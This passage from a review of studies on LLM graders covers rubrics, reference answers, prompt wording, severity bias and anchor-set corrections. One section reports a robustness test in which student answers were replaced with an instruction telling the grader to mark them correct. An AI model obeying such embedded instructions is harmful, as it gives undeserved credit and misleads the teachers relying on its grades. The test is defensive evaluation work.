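| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 | +1.27 | +3.04 |

Context raised kappa by only about 0.06 on average, because losses for some models partly offset large gains for others. Across all ways of combining runs, the highest kappa was 0.53 in the blind setting and 0.69 in the full setting, compared with 0.76 between the two human annotators.

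In the bias columns, context raised the average grade for 12 of the 13 model versions, whereas it had lowered grades in the six-model comparison above. In the most extreme case, Kimi gave a worthless proof an average of 0.69 points without context and 7 points in all 16 runs with context. On another worthless proof, GPT-5 mini identified the opening definition as wrong but gave partial credit to later steps that depended on it.

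Ospanov and colleagues think that the full prompt encourages this because it requires a separate score for each line of the marking scheme, while the blind prompt requires only one overall grade. A weak grader can then award points for naming the right theorem without checking whether the argument is valid. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi overscored about as much (by 2.34 points) with the prompt from Luong and colleagues, which supplies the same material but requires only a single grade.

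The way the researchers made the flawed proofs probably matters more. They made each one by inserting errors into the reference solution, so it still has the right theorems in the right order and closely matches the reference when a grader compares the two. Results for Qwen3.5-9B support this. On the 435 proofs that models had written themselves, context raised its kappa from 0.47 to 0.70 and cut its bias from 1.98 to 1.11 points. On the proofs with inserted errors, context left its kappa near zero and raised its bias from 0.63 to 3.23 points. Teachers should therefore be most wary when an answer closely imitates a reference solution, for example because a student memorized one without understanding it.

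The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 make 200 flawed proofs. It inserted errors to match a target grade, then criticized and revised each proof until it accepted the proof twice in a row. Experts graded 50 of these proofs, and their grades agreed well with the targets (kappa 0.78). Context again helped the stronger graders in single runs, raising kappa from 0.46 to 0.64 for GPT-5, but made almost no difference for Kimi (0.36 and 0.35) or GPT-5 mini (0.44 both times).

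### Do reference answers penalize valid alternatives?

A student may solve a problem correctly by a method that the reference answer doesn't use. A grader that checks for the reference's steps could then deduct points.

The closest test is in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, which compared two instructions for using the reference and marking scheme in the prompt. The flexible instruction was to credit valid alternatives, and the strict one was to penalize any departure from the scheme. Under the strict instruction, each of the three models tested gave an average grade 0.3 to 0.4 points lower and was slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. For o3, the rank correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.46.

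The strict instruction still reduced the average error of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, because both had been grading too high. Subtracting about a third of a point from every grade would have corrected the same leniency without changing the ranking. The results don't separate out proofs that used an unexpected method, so they don't show how often the strict instruction penalized a valid proof for its method.

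A rubric derived from one solution can have the same problem. Experts who reviewed the model-written marking schemes noticed that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official solution. On one problem, the competition's own scheme instead gave partial credit for proving a weaker bound by any method. RefGrader's choice of the closest reference should reduce the risk, but the experiment did not compare it with a randomly chosen reference. A direct test would grade correct answers that use unusual methods, with and without the reference.

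### Short answers graded with a rubric

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade short science answers from SciEntsBank with the question, a reference answer and a rubric in the prompt. With only two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", the model matched the human label for 76% of answers (kappa 0.51). With five labels, it matched 57% (kappa 0.34). It often confused correct answers with partially correct ones, and it labelled many irrelevant answers partially correct. Every prompt included the rubric, so these figures don't show how much the rubric helped.

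The researchers also graded each answer ten times and accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed. With five labels, raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% increased the accuracy of accepted grades from 59.3% to 64.1%, but reduced the share of answers with an accepted grade from 92.8% to 54%. These figures imply that about 53% of the additional grades rejected at 95% were correct, so the stricter rule sends many correct grades to a human for a modest gain in accuracy.

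To test robustness, Deng and colleagues changed the wording of the student answers. Paraphrasing had little effect on grading accuracy, but typing errors, scanning errors and irrelevant extra words lowered it, and automatic synonym replacement lowered it most. Some of the drop from synonym replacement may not be grading error, because a synonym can change the meaning of a scientific sentence and make a correct answer wrong.

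Another test replaced whole answers with fixed text, such as "I don't know", an instruction to mark the answer correct, or an imitation of the scoring format. The model rejected over 90% of the answers for each text used. When the answer was just the word "solution", the model sometimes constructed a correct justification from the reference answer and credited the student with it. So a reference can also lead to undeserved credit. The test didn't include plausible answers with an added instruction, which may be harder to catch.

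### Making a vague criterion checkable

Chu, Li and colleagues, in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, use a grader's mistakes to revise its rubric. In one example from teacher education, teachers' comments on a student's ratio work are scored from 0 to 2. Human graders gave 38 comments in one batch a 0. The LLM grader gave 25 of these a 1 and 7 a 2.

The rubric reserved 0 for comments with generic or absent analysis, which leaves "generic" open to interpretation. Many of the overscored comments said that the student had "some understanding" without pointing to anything in the student's work, and the grader accepted the phrase as analysis. A checkable version of the criterion, based on the paper's diagnosis, could look like this:

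| Version | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Vague | Give 0 if the analysis is generic or absent. |
| Checkable | Give 0 unless the comment cites a specific part of the student's work and explains what it shows about multiplicative reasoning. A statement that the student has "some understanding" does not count by itself. |

The new version gives a 0 to "The student's reasoning is valid" but not to "The student doubled both the number of pens and the price, so the ratio stayed the same." The grader now has to look for a cited piece of work and an explanation, and a person can easily check whether both are there.

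The method makes such revisions automatically. It grades a batch of human-scored answers and counts each type of mistake, such as giving a 1 where people gave a 0. For each of the most common types, a language model reads some examples, with correctly graded answers for contrast, and proposes new rules. Another step combines the rules and checks for conflicts, because a rule that stops the grader from giving too many 1s may make it too harsh elsewhere. The method then tests the revised rubrics on more human-scored answers and repeats the process with the best rubrics.

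Chu and colleagues report that revising the rubric separately for each type of mistake gave better results than earlier methods, which revise it from a mixture of errors. The approach requires human scores, and any quirks in those scores will carry over into the rubric. A teacher should therefore try the revised rubric on answers that weren't used to revise it, and read the new rules to check that they still describe good work.

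### Graded examples, source documents and earlier grades

The evidence on graded examples is mixed. In the clock-drawing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the examples helped GPT-5 much more with the best drawings than with the worst. Examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro with a different task, writing marking schemes for proofs. Two experts compared schemes for 36 problems, written with and without sample schemes in the prompt, and both slightly preferred the ones written without.

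A single graded example might also pull grades toward its own score. Ospanov and colleagues' main prompt presents the reference solution as an example with a sample grading. A correct solution would normally receive full marks, so the example could have contributed to the high grades in the full setting. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because Kimi and Qwen3.5-27B overscored by similar amounts with two other prompts without a graded example. A teacher who uses examples can reduce the risk by including weak, middling and strong answers.

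The closest evidence on giving graders source documents and a student's earlier answers is the filenames wrongly penalized in the Linux exam. The experiment never gave graders the earlier answers, so it doesn't show how many of the errors those answers would have prevented.

Earlier grades could also influence later ones, since a long run of high grades may make another high grade more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Quantitative Analysis*, five models from 2024 graded exam answers, sometimes one criterion at a time. Every version of the prompt for grading by criterion included the scores for earlier criteria, so the results can't show whether those scores influenced later ones.

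None of these experiments measures how much one student's answer or grade affects the next student's grade. Grading each student in a separate call avoids the problem. A teacher who prefers to grade several at once can test for this by having the model grade one middling answer alone, after several weak answers, and after several strong ones. If the grade changes more than it does between repeat runs of the same prompt, the earlier answers are affecting it.

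## How wording, order and the division of the task change scores

After settling on a rubric and a reference answer, a teacher still has to decide how to ask the model for a grade. The teacher can ask for one overall score or a decision on each point, list the grades from best to worst or worst to best, and tell the model to be strict. These choices often change many scores but much less often bring them closer to expert grades.

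### RAND's comparison of five methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods. The simplest, a single rubric, puts the instruction, the experts' rubric with a description of each score, the question and the answer in one call. In metaprompting, a language model first rewrites the rubric by adding an expert role, breaking broad criteria into observable rules and writing examples for awkward cases. The grader then uses the new version.

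Two of the methods divide grading into smaller steps. The list-of-items method uses a separate model call to score each item an answer should contain as 0 or 1, then adds up the scores. Criteria decomposition, which is for rubrics without such a list, uses OpenAI's o4-mini to turn the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and software sets the weight of each one.

The last method uses DSPy, a software framework that tries different instructions and examples in a prompt, measures each version's grading error on a set of graded answers, and keeps the best version. Human-graded answers are scarce, so the researchers tuned both the DSPy prompt and the tree's weights on synthetic answers. They had GPT-4.1 write answers meant to deserve particular scores and kept only those that o4-mini gave the intended score.

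People had already graded all the test material: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers to specialist biology questions (BioTAQ), and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The graders were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their mini versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of which is a reasoning model. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the scale. Each row covers all five graders except the TwistDNA row, which covers only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

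| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Divided task | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 12.9% | 13.5% | 15.6% (tree) | 25.8% |
| HarmBench | 11.9% | 45.4% | 25.7% (tree) | 20.5% |
| BioTAQ | 16.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% (list) | 21.5% |
| TwistDNA | 4.6% | 7.7% | 8.4% (list) | 18.8% |

The report's headline result for the single rubric, a drop in errors of 9 to 25 percentage points, measures the benefit of a better model rather than the rubric, because it compares these graders with weaker models that used the same rubric. The evidence for the single rubric over other prompts is the differences in the table.

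The single rubric's main advantage in these tests is that it is rarely much worse than the best method. In the results behind the table, it was more than three points worse only once, when Claude 3.5 Haiku graded BioTAQ. Metaprompting did about as well on the essays, and the list of items did better on BioTAQ.

One likely reason is that the single rubric used the experts' own wording. The experts had graded with that rubric, so rewriting it risked changing the criteria the model applied. Dev and colleagues also suggest that metaprompting added noise and that DSPy and the criteria trees fitted the synthetic answers too closely.

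Some prompts seem to have failed completely. On HarmBench, metaprompting gave four of the five models an error of 43.6% or 43.7%. On TwistDNA, all three models in the table had an error of 18.8% with DSPy. Different models are unlikely to reach the same error if they judge each answer on its merits, so these prompts may have led them to give nearly every answer the same score.

The list of items helped the three cheaper models on BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 items. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse with the list, perhaps because they could already handle many criteria in one prompt.

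### Extracting the evidence before scoring

In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues divided the task differently, into two calls. The first lists the evidence in a student's answer that matters for the rubric. The second receives this list, the rubric and the original answer, and gives the score.

In one task, students had to draw a conclusion from an experiment on stretching plastics and suggest two improvements. One student concluded that plastic B stretched the most, and suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The first model call recorded the conclusion and the suggestion about the weight but left out the type of plastic. The second call gave 2 points out of 3. A teacher can see what this grade depends on and decide whether the omitted suggestion deserved credit.

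The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, for a single scoring call and then for AutoSCORE.

| Material | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.26 |
| Biology answers | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| English answers | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.35 → 0.45 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.19 |

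Agreement rose in nine of the twelve cases. Every model improved on the English answers and the essays, whose rubrics have four or five components. In biology, where grading mostly means counting key points, both Llama models got worse. The 70B model matched the human score exactly on 74% of answers, down from 82%. Wang and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the extraction can outweigh its benefits on such a simple task.

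The reported gains are especially large for small models, but they are relative. The 8B model's kappa on the science answers rose by 74%, but only to 0.26. In the text, GPT-4o's accuracy on the essays rises by 26.9%, whereas in the results table it falls from 28.0% to 26.9%.

Two differences between AutoSCORE and RAND's divided methods could explain their different results. RAND's methods calculate the score from separate decisions, so no call scores the whole answer. AutoSCORE's second call still has the full answer and can correct a poor extraction. The AutoSCORE researchers also wrote each rubric's list of components by hand, while o4-mini wrote RAND's criteria trees. The single-call grader didn't have the handwritten list, so some of AutoSCORE's gain may come from the list itself. Giving the single-call grader the same list would test this.

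AutoSCORE takes longer per answer than a single call. A teacher with a strong model and a clear rubric can reasonably start with one call. Dividing the task is worth trying if the model is small or the rubric has many separate parts. Scoring each criterion in its own call may also keep an answer's performance on one criterion from affecting its score on another.

### How much the prompt, scale and model matter

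In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models rate how positive 501 sentences were and how toxic another 521 were. The experiment varied the scale (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 or 0 to 100) and the prompt. The three prompts ranged in length from a bare instruction to one that described the score levels, set out a reasoning procedure and included many examples.

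The researchers converted every rating to a 1–7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 or 15 people. The table shows how many points the results changed by when only one choice changed.

| Choice | Bias: sentiment | Bias: toxicity | Error per sentence: sentiment | Error per sentence: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
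| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The average error per sentence was 0.37 points for sentiment, and the published averages imply about 0.62 for toxicity. Changing one choice therefore changed the error by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

The choice of model, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the dominant source of variation, had the most influence on whether ratings were too high or too low. However, the scale changed the size of the toxicity bias more, and the model had the smallest effect on toxicity errors. Most of the scale's effect came from the −3 to 3 version, on which graders rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. They probably treated 0 as "not toxic", as in the experiment by Jo, Kim and Hee. Longer prompts, which explained the scores, reduced the problem.

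In a second task, the same models were given the correct answer to each question and judged whether 600 responses to very difficult questions were right. They were 96.5% accurate on average. Changing the prompt changed accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, changing the model by 1.2, and changing the amount of reasoning by 0.1.

The prompt had a larger effect on the kind of mistake. Wrong answers that the grader accepted made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, a grader makes only about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the longest prompt would lead it to accept about six fewer wrong answers and reject about six more right ones.

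The accuracy figures are probably too high because the researchers based most of the reference answers on the graders' own verdicts. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on a case, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They decided the other 47 cases by hand. A mistake that nearly all the graders shared would therefore count as correct.

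No single model did best across the rating tasks. Five models ranked first under at least one combination of prompt and scale for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first under four of the toxicity combinations and ninth under two others. Averaging the ratings of three models was more dependable and reduced the average bias by 35% to 37%.

### Rubric order, score labels and a full-mark answer

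Changes to a rubric can alter individual scores even when they don't affect its meaning. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Li, Dou and colleagues started with a rubric that described scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order, then listed the descriptions in descending or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows, for two of their five graders, the share of scores that changed and the rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 human-scored responses.

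| Rubric | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Descending order | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Reversing the order changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores but barely affected the correlation. The average change across all the responses was about half a point, so most of the changes must have been small. The experiment did not repeat the original prompt, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

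Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as descending order or letter grades. Descending order slightly improved the correlation with human scores in eight of ten comparisons, but it lowered the correlation in seven of ten comparisons on two other datasets, where GPT-4.1 supplied the reference scores. They also advise against random order, even though it gave GPT-4o its best result in the table. The safest conclusion is that users should keep one format for the whole class or benchmark.

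Adding a reference answer had a larger and more consistent effect. A reference labelled as worth 5 points changed 35% to 49% of scores and generally gave the best or nearly the best correlation with human scores. GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.567 without a reference to 0.605 with a full-mark reference and a majority vote over three runs, though part of that gain may come from the vote.

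References labelled with lower scores were riskier because, when given one worth between 1 and 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the student's answer a similar score. This supports the earlier suspicion that a single graded example can pull other grades toward its own.

### Essay prompts that work for one model and fail for another

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested 27 prompts on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. The prompts combined three levels of rubric detail (none, a summary or the full rubric), three levels of information about the usual distribution of grades, and three ways of reaching a mark. The model either gave a mark directly, evaluated several aspects of the essay first, or chose a grade band and then a mark within it.

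Rubric detail explained 57% of the differences in error between prompts for Gemini 3 Flash. The method of reaching a mark explained 35% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude Opus 4.6, where the information about grades explained another 24%. These percentages are uncertain because each comes from only 27 prompts. They also describe differences between prompts, not between essays. In an analysis of individual marks, the prompt accounted for at most 2% of the variation.

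A bad combination of model and prompt could still make the grader useless. The table shows the typical error in marks out of 100, calculated as a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. The last column shows the error from giving every essay its university's average mark.

| University | Best combination | Worst combination | Average mark for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
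| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

In every row, the best and worst results come from different models as well as different prompts, so the gap between them is not purely the effect of the prompt. The best prompts at universities A and C also included the usual distribution of marks. That information can reduce errors by moving marks toward the right average, without making the model better at telling a strong essay from a weak one.

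*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports that when five open models gave essays one overall score, all five agreed more with people if the prompt included the full rubric rather than little more than the scale. Llama 3.1 70B's weighted kappa, for example, rose from 0.53 to 0.60. But when the models scored several traits, such as grammar and organization, naming the traits worked better than also describing them in seven of ten comparisons.

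The researchers suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. Part of the drop in agreement may instead come from harsher scoring. On one dataset, the full rubric lowered Llama 70B's kappa for cohesion from 0.57 to 0.41 and moved its average score from 0.12 points too low to 0.55 points too low. Correcting the average might recover some of the lost agreement.

Every prompt in this experiment called the model an "expert grader", so the results don't show whether the role helped. In the repeated-grading experiments by Korthals and colleagues, asking the model to act as a strict or lenient grader made little difference.

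### Telling the grader to be strict

Suppose a grader gives strong essays a 9 and weak ones an 8. If a strict instruction changes these scores to 7 and 6, the average falls but the gap stays the same. If the scores become 9 and 5, the grader separates the two groups better. A wider spread alone does not show an improvement, because a grader that was harsh at random would also produce one.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B grade explanations written by four models on nine criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The original prompt already said that evaluations should be "very critical", but many averages were above 4.5. Overton then added three lines telling the grader to be harsh but fair.

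The average score across the criteria fell by about 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on which model wrote the explanations, and the scores spread out more. The published averages give little support for Overton's conclusion that harshness made the grader more discriminating. Overton included Command A as the best performer on the underlying task and Gemma 3 as a weak one, but their averages over the nine criteria differed by only 0.02 points before the change and 0.04 after it.

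The average coherence score for GPT-OSS's own explanations changed the most, falling from 4.86 to 3.63. The harsh prompt may have exposed a real weakness in them or made the grader score them too low, and there is no way to tell which without human scores.

Where human grades are available for comparison, strict instructions have mostly changed the average grade. For example, the strict instruction in the proof-grading experiment described earlier lowered grades without improving the ranking.

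### Different scales, similar rankings

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts for grading solutions to research-level mathematics problems without a reference answer. The researchers' usual prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10, another used a 0–7 proof-grading scale, and the third asked only whether the solution was correct. Two GPT-OSS models graded each solution 64 times with each prompt, and the researchers averaged the results.

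The prompts produced scores on different scales but nearly the same rankings, with pairwise rank correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. Averaging 64 runs removes most of the random variation, so rankings from single runs would probably agree less.

Agreement between prompts doesn't show that the ranking is right. With the usual prompt, GPT-OSS-120B scored a correct solution above an incorrect one only about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Another prompt that produces almost the same order must repeat many of the same mistakes.

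The Qwen graders, especially the largest, Qwen3-235B, gave most solutions scores near 10. Qwen3-235B still separated correct solutions from incorrect ones almost as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, at 69%. Averaging 64 scores can reveal small differences that can't be seen in a single 9 or 10. Son and colleagues compared the three prompts only on the GPT-OSS graders, so their results don't show whether different wording would have lowered Qwen's scores.

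### Choosing a prompt without fooling yourself

The changes that have helped in several experiments give the grader information it would otherwise have to infer. Explaining what the scores mean reduced errors on scales with an unusual maximum or a zero in the middle. Providing a reference answer that deserves full marks usually improves agreement with human scores, although it led some graders to score mathematical proofs too high. Changing the rubric order or score labels, or telling the grader to be strict, mostly raises or lowers scores or slightly changes their ranking.

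When many prompts are tried, the one with the lowest error may also have come first by chance. Suppose 27 prompts are equally good, and chance makes their measured errors vary independently with a standard deviation of half a mark. The one with the lowest error will look about one mark better than it is. Corsi and colleagues used the same essays to choose their best combinations and to report the errors, with only about 50 essays per university. They acknowledge that this exaggerates the gap between best and worst, and have kept 611 other essays for a later test.

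Automatic optimization carries the same risk, since it can try far more prompts than a person would. It can also fail when the answers used for tuning differ from the real ones. On HarmBench, a prompt that RAND tuned with DSPy on synthetic answers raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 46.9%. Chu and colleagues' rubric-revision method learned from human-scored answers and had better results, so the synthetic answers may have contributed more to the error than the automation did. With either approach, a teacher should choose the prompt on one batch of human-graded answers and measure its error on another.

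## Why a consistent grader can still be wrong

Testing a grader on new human-graded answers is only as good as the statistic used to compare the marks. The most detailed evidence comes from the audit behind the dependability figures given earlier, *LLM Judges as Raters*. *LLM Judges as Raters* fixed its hypotheses and methods in advance and had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen grade 2,377 student essays at least three times each. The essays included 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, a national exam that scores five skills from 0 to 200 each, for a total out of 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays, and two trained people had marked each one. The models gave scores without written reasons.

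### Scores 219 points apart

On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Although the two models' averages were 219 points apart, their correlations with the human scores were almost the same. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, and the table shows eight of them.

| Grader | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
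|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

A small example shows why correlation misses the gap. Suppose human markers and two models score three essays like this:

| Essay | Human | Grader A | Grader B |
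|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 550 | 331 |
| 2 | 600 | 710 | 491 |
| 3 | 700 | 630 | 411 |
| Average | 600 | 630 | 411 |

The first step in calculating a correlation is to subtract each marker's average from their marks. The human marks become −100, 0 and 100, and grader A's become −80, 80 and 0. Grader B's marks also become −80, 80 and 0, because its marks and its average are both 219 points lower than A's. Both graders therefore have a correlation of 0.5 with the human marks. But with a pass mark of 600, grader A passes the same two essays as the human markers, while grader B passes none.

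The human scores for the Brazilian essays come from websites that correct practice essays, with one score per essay and no record of who gave it. The estimate that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too harsh may therefore not be exact, but the 219-point gap between the models does not depend on the human scores. The English essays allow a better comparison with people. The two trained markers' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Those figures compare the harshest and most lenient of 11 models with only two people, but the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much when measured by standard deviation.

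All 11 models that graded the English essays were harsher than the trained markers on all four sets. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient model on the Brazilian essays, scored the English ones too low by an average of 19% of the scale. Rewording the rubric barely changed the models' order of harshness on the Brazilian essays but changed it considerably on the English ones. An offset measured on one exam may therefore be wrong for another. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found that nine models also differed from people in severity and use of the scale when rating hate speech.

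### Stable scores that stay inaccurate

In percentages, the breakdown of the Brazilian scores used earlier to calculate dependability looks like this:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their prompts | 60% |
| Differences in severity between models | 17% |
| Models' disagreements about particular essays | 14% |
| Models' disagreements about particular prompts | 1% |
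| Differences between repeated gradings | 8% |

Averaging repeats reduces only the last 8%, much of which came from the temperature setting of 0.7. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model, but no model's average score moved by more than 9 points, so the models remained about as harsh as before.

If variation between repeated gradings is the only error counted, nine of the twelve models reached a dependability of 0.80 with one grading, and the other three reached it with two. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best model's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained markers (0.85 points against 0.63, 0.69 against 0.52, and 3.54 against 1.88). On the fourth set, the best model's error was slightly smaller than the difference between the markers (2.63 against 2.74).

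### Predictions that failed

The results of *LLM Judges as Raters* supported two of its six main predictions: that models differ greatly in severity, and that one or two gradings give a stable score. The prediction that models would be as accurate as a second trained marker failed on three of the four English sets.

The audit also predicted that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people. The correction swapped some neighboring models in the ranking, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance could produce differences of up to about 0.107. The test could have missed a smaller effect. Another prediction was that a new version of a model could differ in severity while agreeing with people as much as before, but in four of five version changes, agreement changed too.

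The remaining prediction was about the halo effect, in which a marker's overall impression of an essay influences every sub-score. A fluent essay might get high marks for its argument because it reads well. The audit measured how strongly a model's sub-scores still moved together after allowing for the essay's overall quality. The models averaged 0.26 on the Brazilian essays, compared with 0.15 for people marking English essays. This narrowly met the criterion for a larger halo effect in models.

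A later check reversed this result, finding a weaker halo effect in models than in people. When both scored the same traits of the same English essays, the models' median halo figure was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other. The two human markers had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The same people's figures had been much lower in the original comparison because the calculation had included different markers, so halo figures from different studies are hard to compare. Scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved the effect in six cheaper models, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Sub-scores that are more independent of each other are not necessarily more accurate, so a teacher who uses them for feedback should still compare them with human ones.

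### Compression that may be an illusion

The models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below them. The models seem to be compressing the scale, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern.

Suppose a hundred essays all deserve 600 points, but by chance human markers give half of them 500 and the other half 700. A perfect grader gives every essay 600. If a researcher groups the essays by human mark, this grader looks 100 points too generous to the essays marked 500 and 100 points too harsh on those marked 700.

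A second human marker solves the problem, because the second marker's errors are independent of the first's. The researcher groups the essays by the first marker's scores, then compares the model's scores with the second marker's. In the example, the second marker's scores average 600 in both groups, so the perfect grader shows no compression. When the audit did this with the English essays, compression was clear on two sets, absent on one and reversed on a set of long narratives. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the earlier result that open-weight models gave an average of 4.00 to essays people had scored 6.

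### Correcting scores with an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of answers that humans have graded. The model grades the same answers, and the correction is the difference between the average human score and the average model score. If the model averages 148 points too low on the anchors, the software adds 148 to all its scores. The audit tested this correction on essays outside the anchor set, in an analysis added after the planned experiments.

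| Correction | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Add the average difference, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Add the average difference, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Add the average difference, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Fit a straight line, 100 anchors | 154 |

Ten anchors gave most of the improvement. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of model scores to that of human scores, had an error of 178, worse than the simple methods, because it overfit the 100 anchors.

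The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, which would also be the typical error of someone who gave every essay the average mark without reading it. The uncorrected models, with an average error of 191, did worse than that. The correlation limits how far a straight-line correction can reduce the error:

smallest typical error = standard deviation of human scores × √(1 − correlation²)

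With a correlation of 0.52, this gives 180 × √(1 − 0.27), or about 154, which is what the straight-line correction achieved. More anchors would hardly help, because the rest of the error comes from disagreements about individual essays, including mistakes in the human scores.

Removing each model's average bias also changes which model looks most accurate. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest uncorrected error, at 243 points, but without its average bias of 189 points, its error would be √(243² − 189²), or about 153, the smallest of the 12 models. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-smallest average bias, after Nova 2 Lite, but without it would have the largest error, at about 180.

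### Who passes after the correction

The audit also applied a pass mark of 600 to scores from Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper models. A false fail is an essay that passes on its human score but fails on the model's score, and a false pass is the reverse. The percentages are shares of all essays.

| Nova Lite's scores | False fails | False passes | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 56% | 1% | 57% |
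| Corrected with 100 anchors | 10% | 16% | 26% |

Adding the same number of points to every essay's score passes good essays that the model had marked too low, but it also passes some weak ones. How many points a school should add depends on which mistake does more harm. About a quarter of the decisions are still wrong after the correction, so none of these models should decide alone who passes.

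Part of that quarter may come from errors in the human scores. For one of the English sets, a human marker can be compared with the models, using the second trained marker's scores as the standard and 4 out of 6 as the pass mark. The first marker wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while the uncorrected models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

### New versions change the marks

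A correction applies only to the model version that graded the anchors. In all five version changes that *LLM Judges as Raters* examined, severity shifted by more than chance would explain.

| Version change | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

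A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its average score fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Grading 100 anchor essays with each version and correcting each version's scores separately removes the false decline, usually to within 13 points. A school can't always keep using the old version; Sonnet 4, for example, became unavailable to the author during the audit.

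The same anchors can reveal a change to the grader that the provider hasn't announced. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that the anchor answers and their human marks never change, so a lasting change in the scores the model gives them must come from the grader. If scores on new work fall while the anchor scores stay the same, the new work is probably weaker.

Twenty anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. The change for a single essay typically varied by at least 47 points around the average, so with 20 essays the average change is uncertain by about 47 / √20, or 10.5 points. That makes a 19-point change hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the uncertainty falls to 4.7 points.

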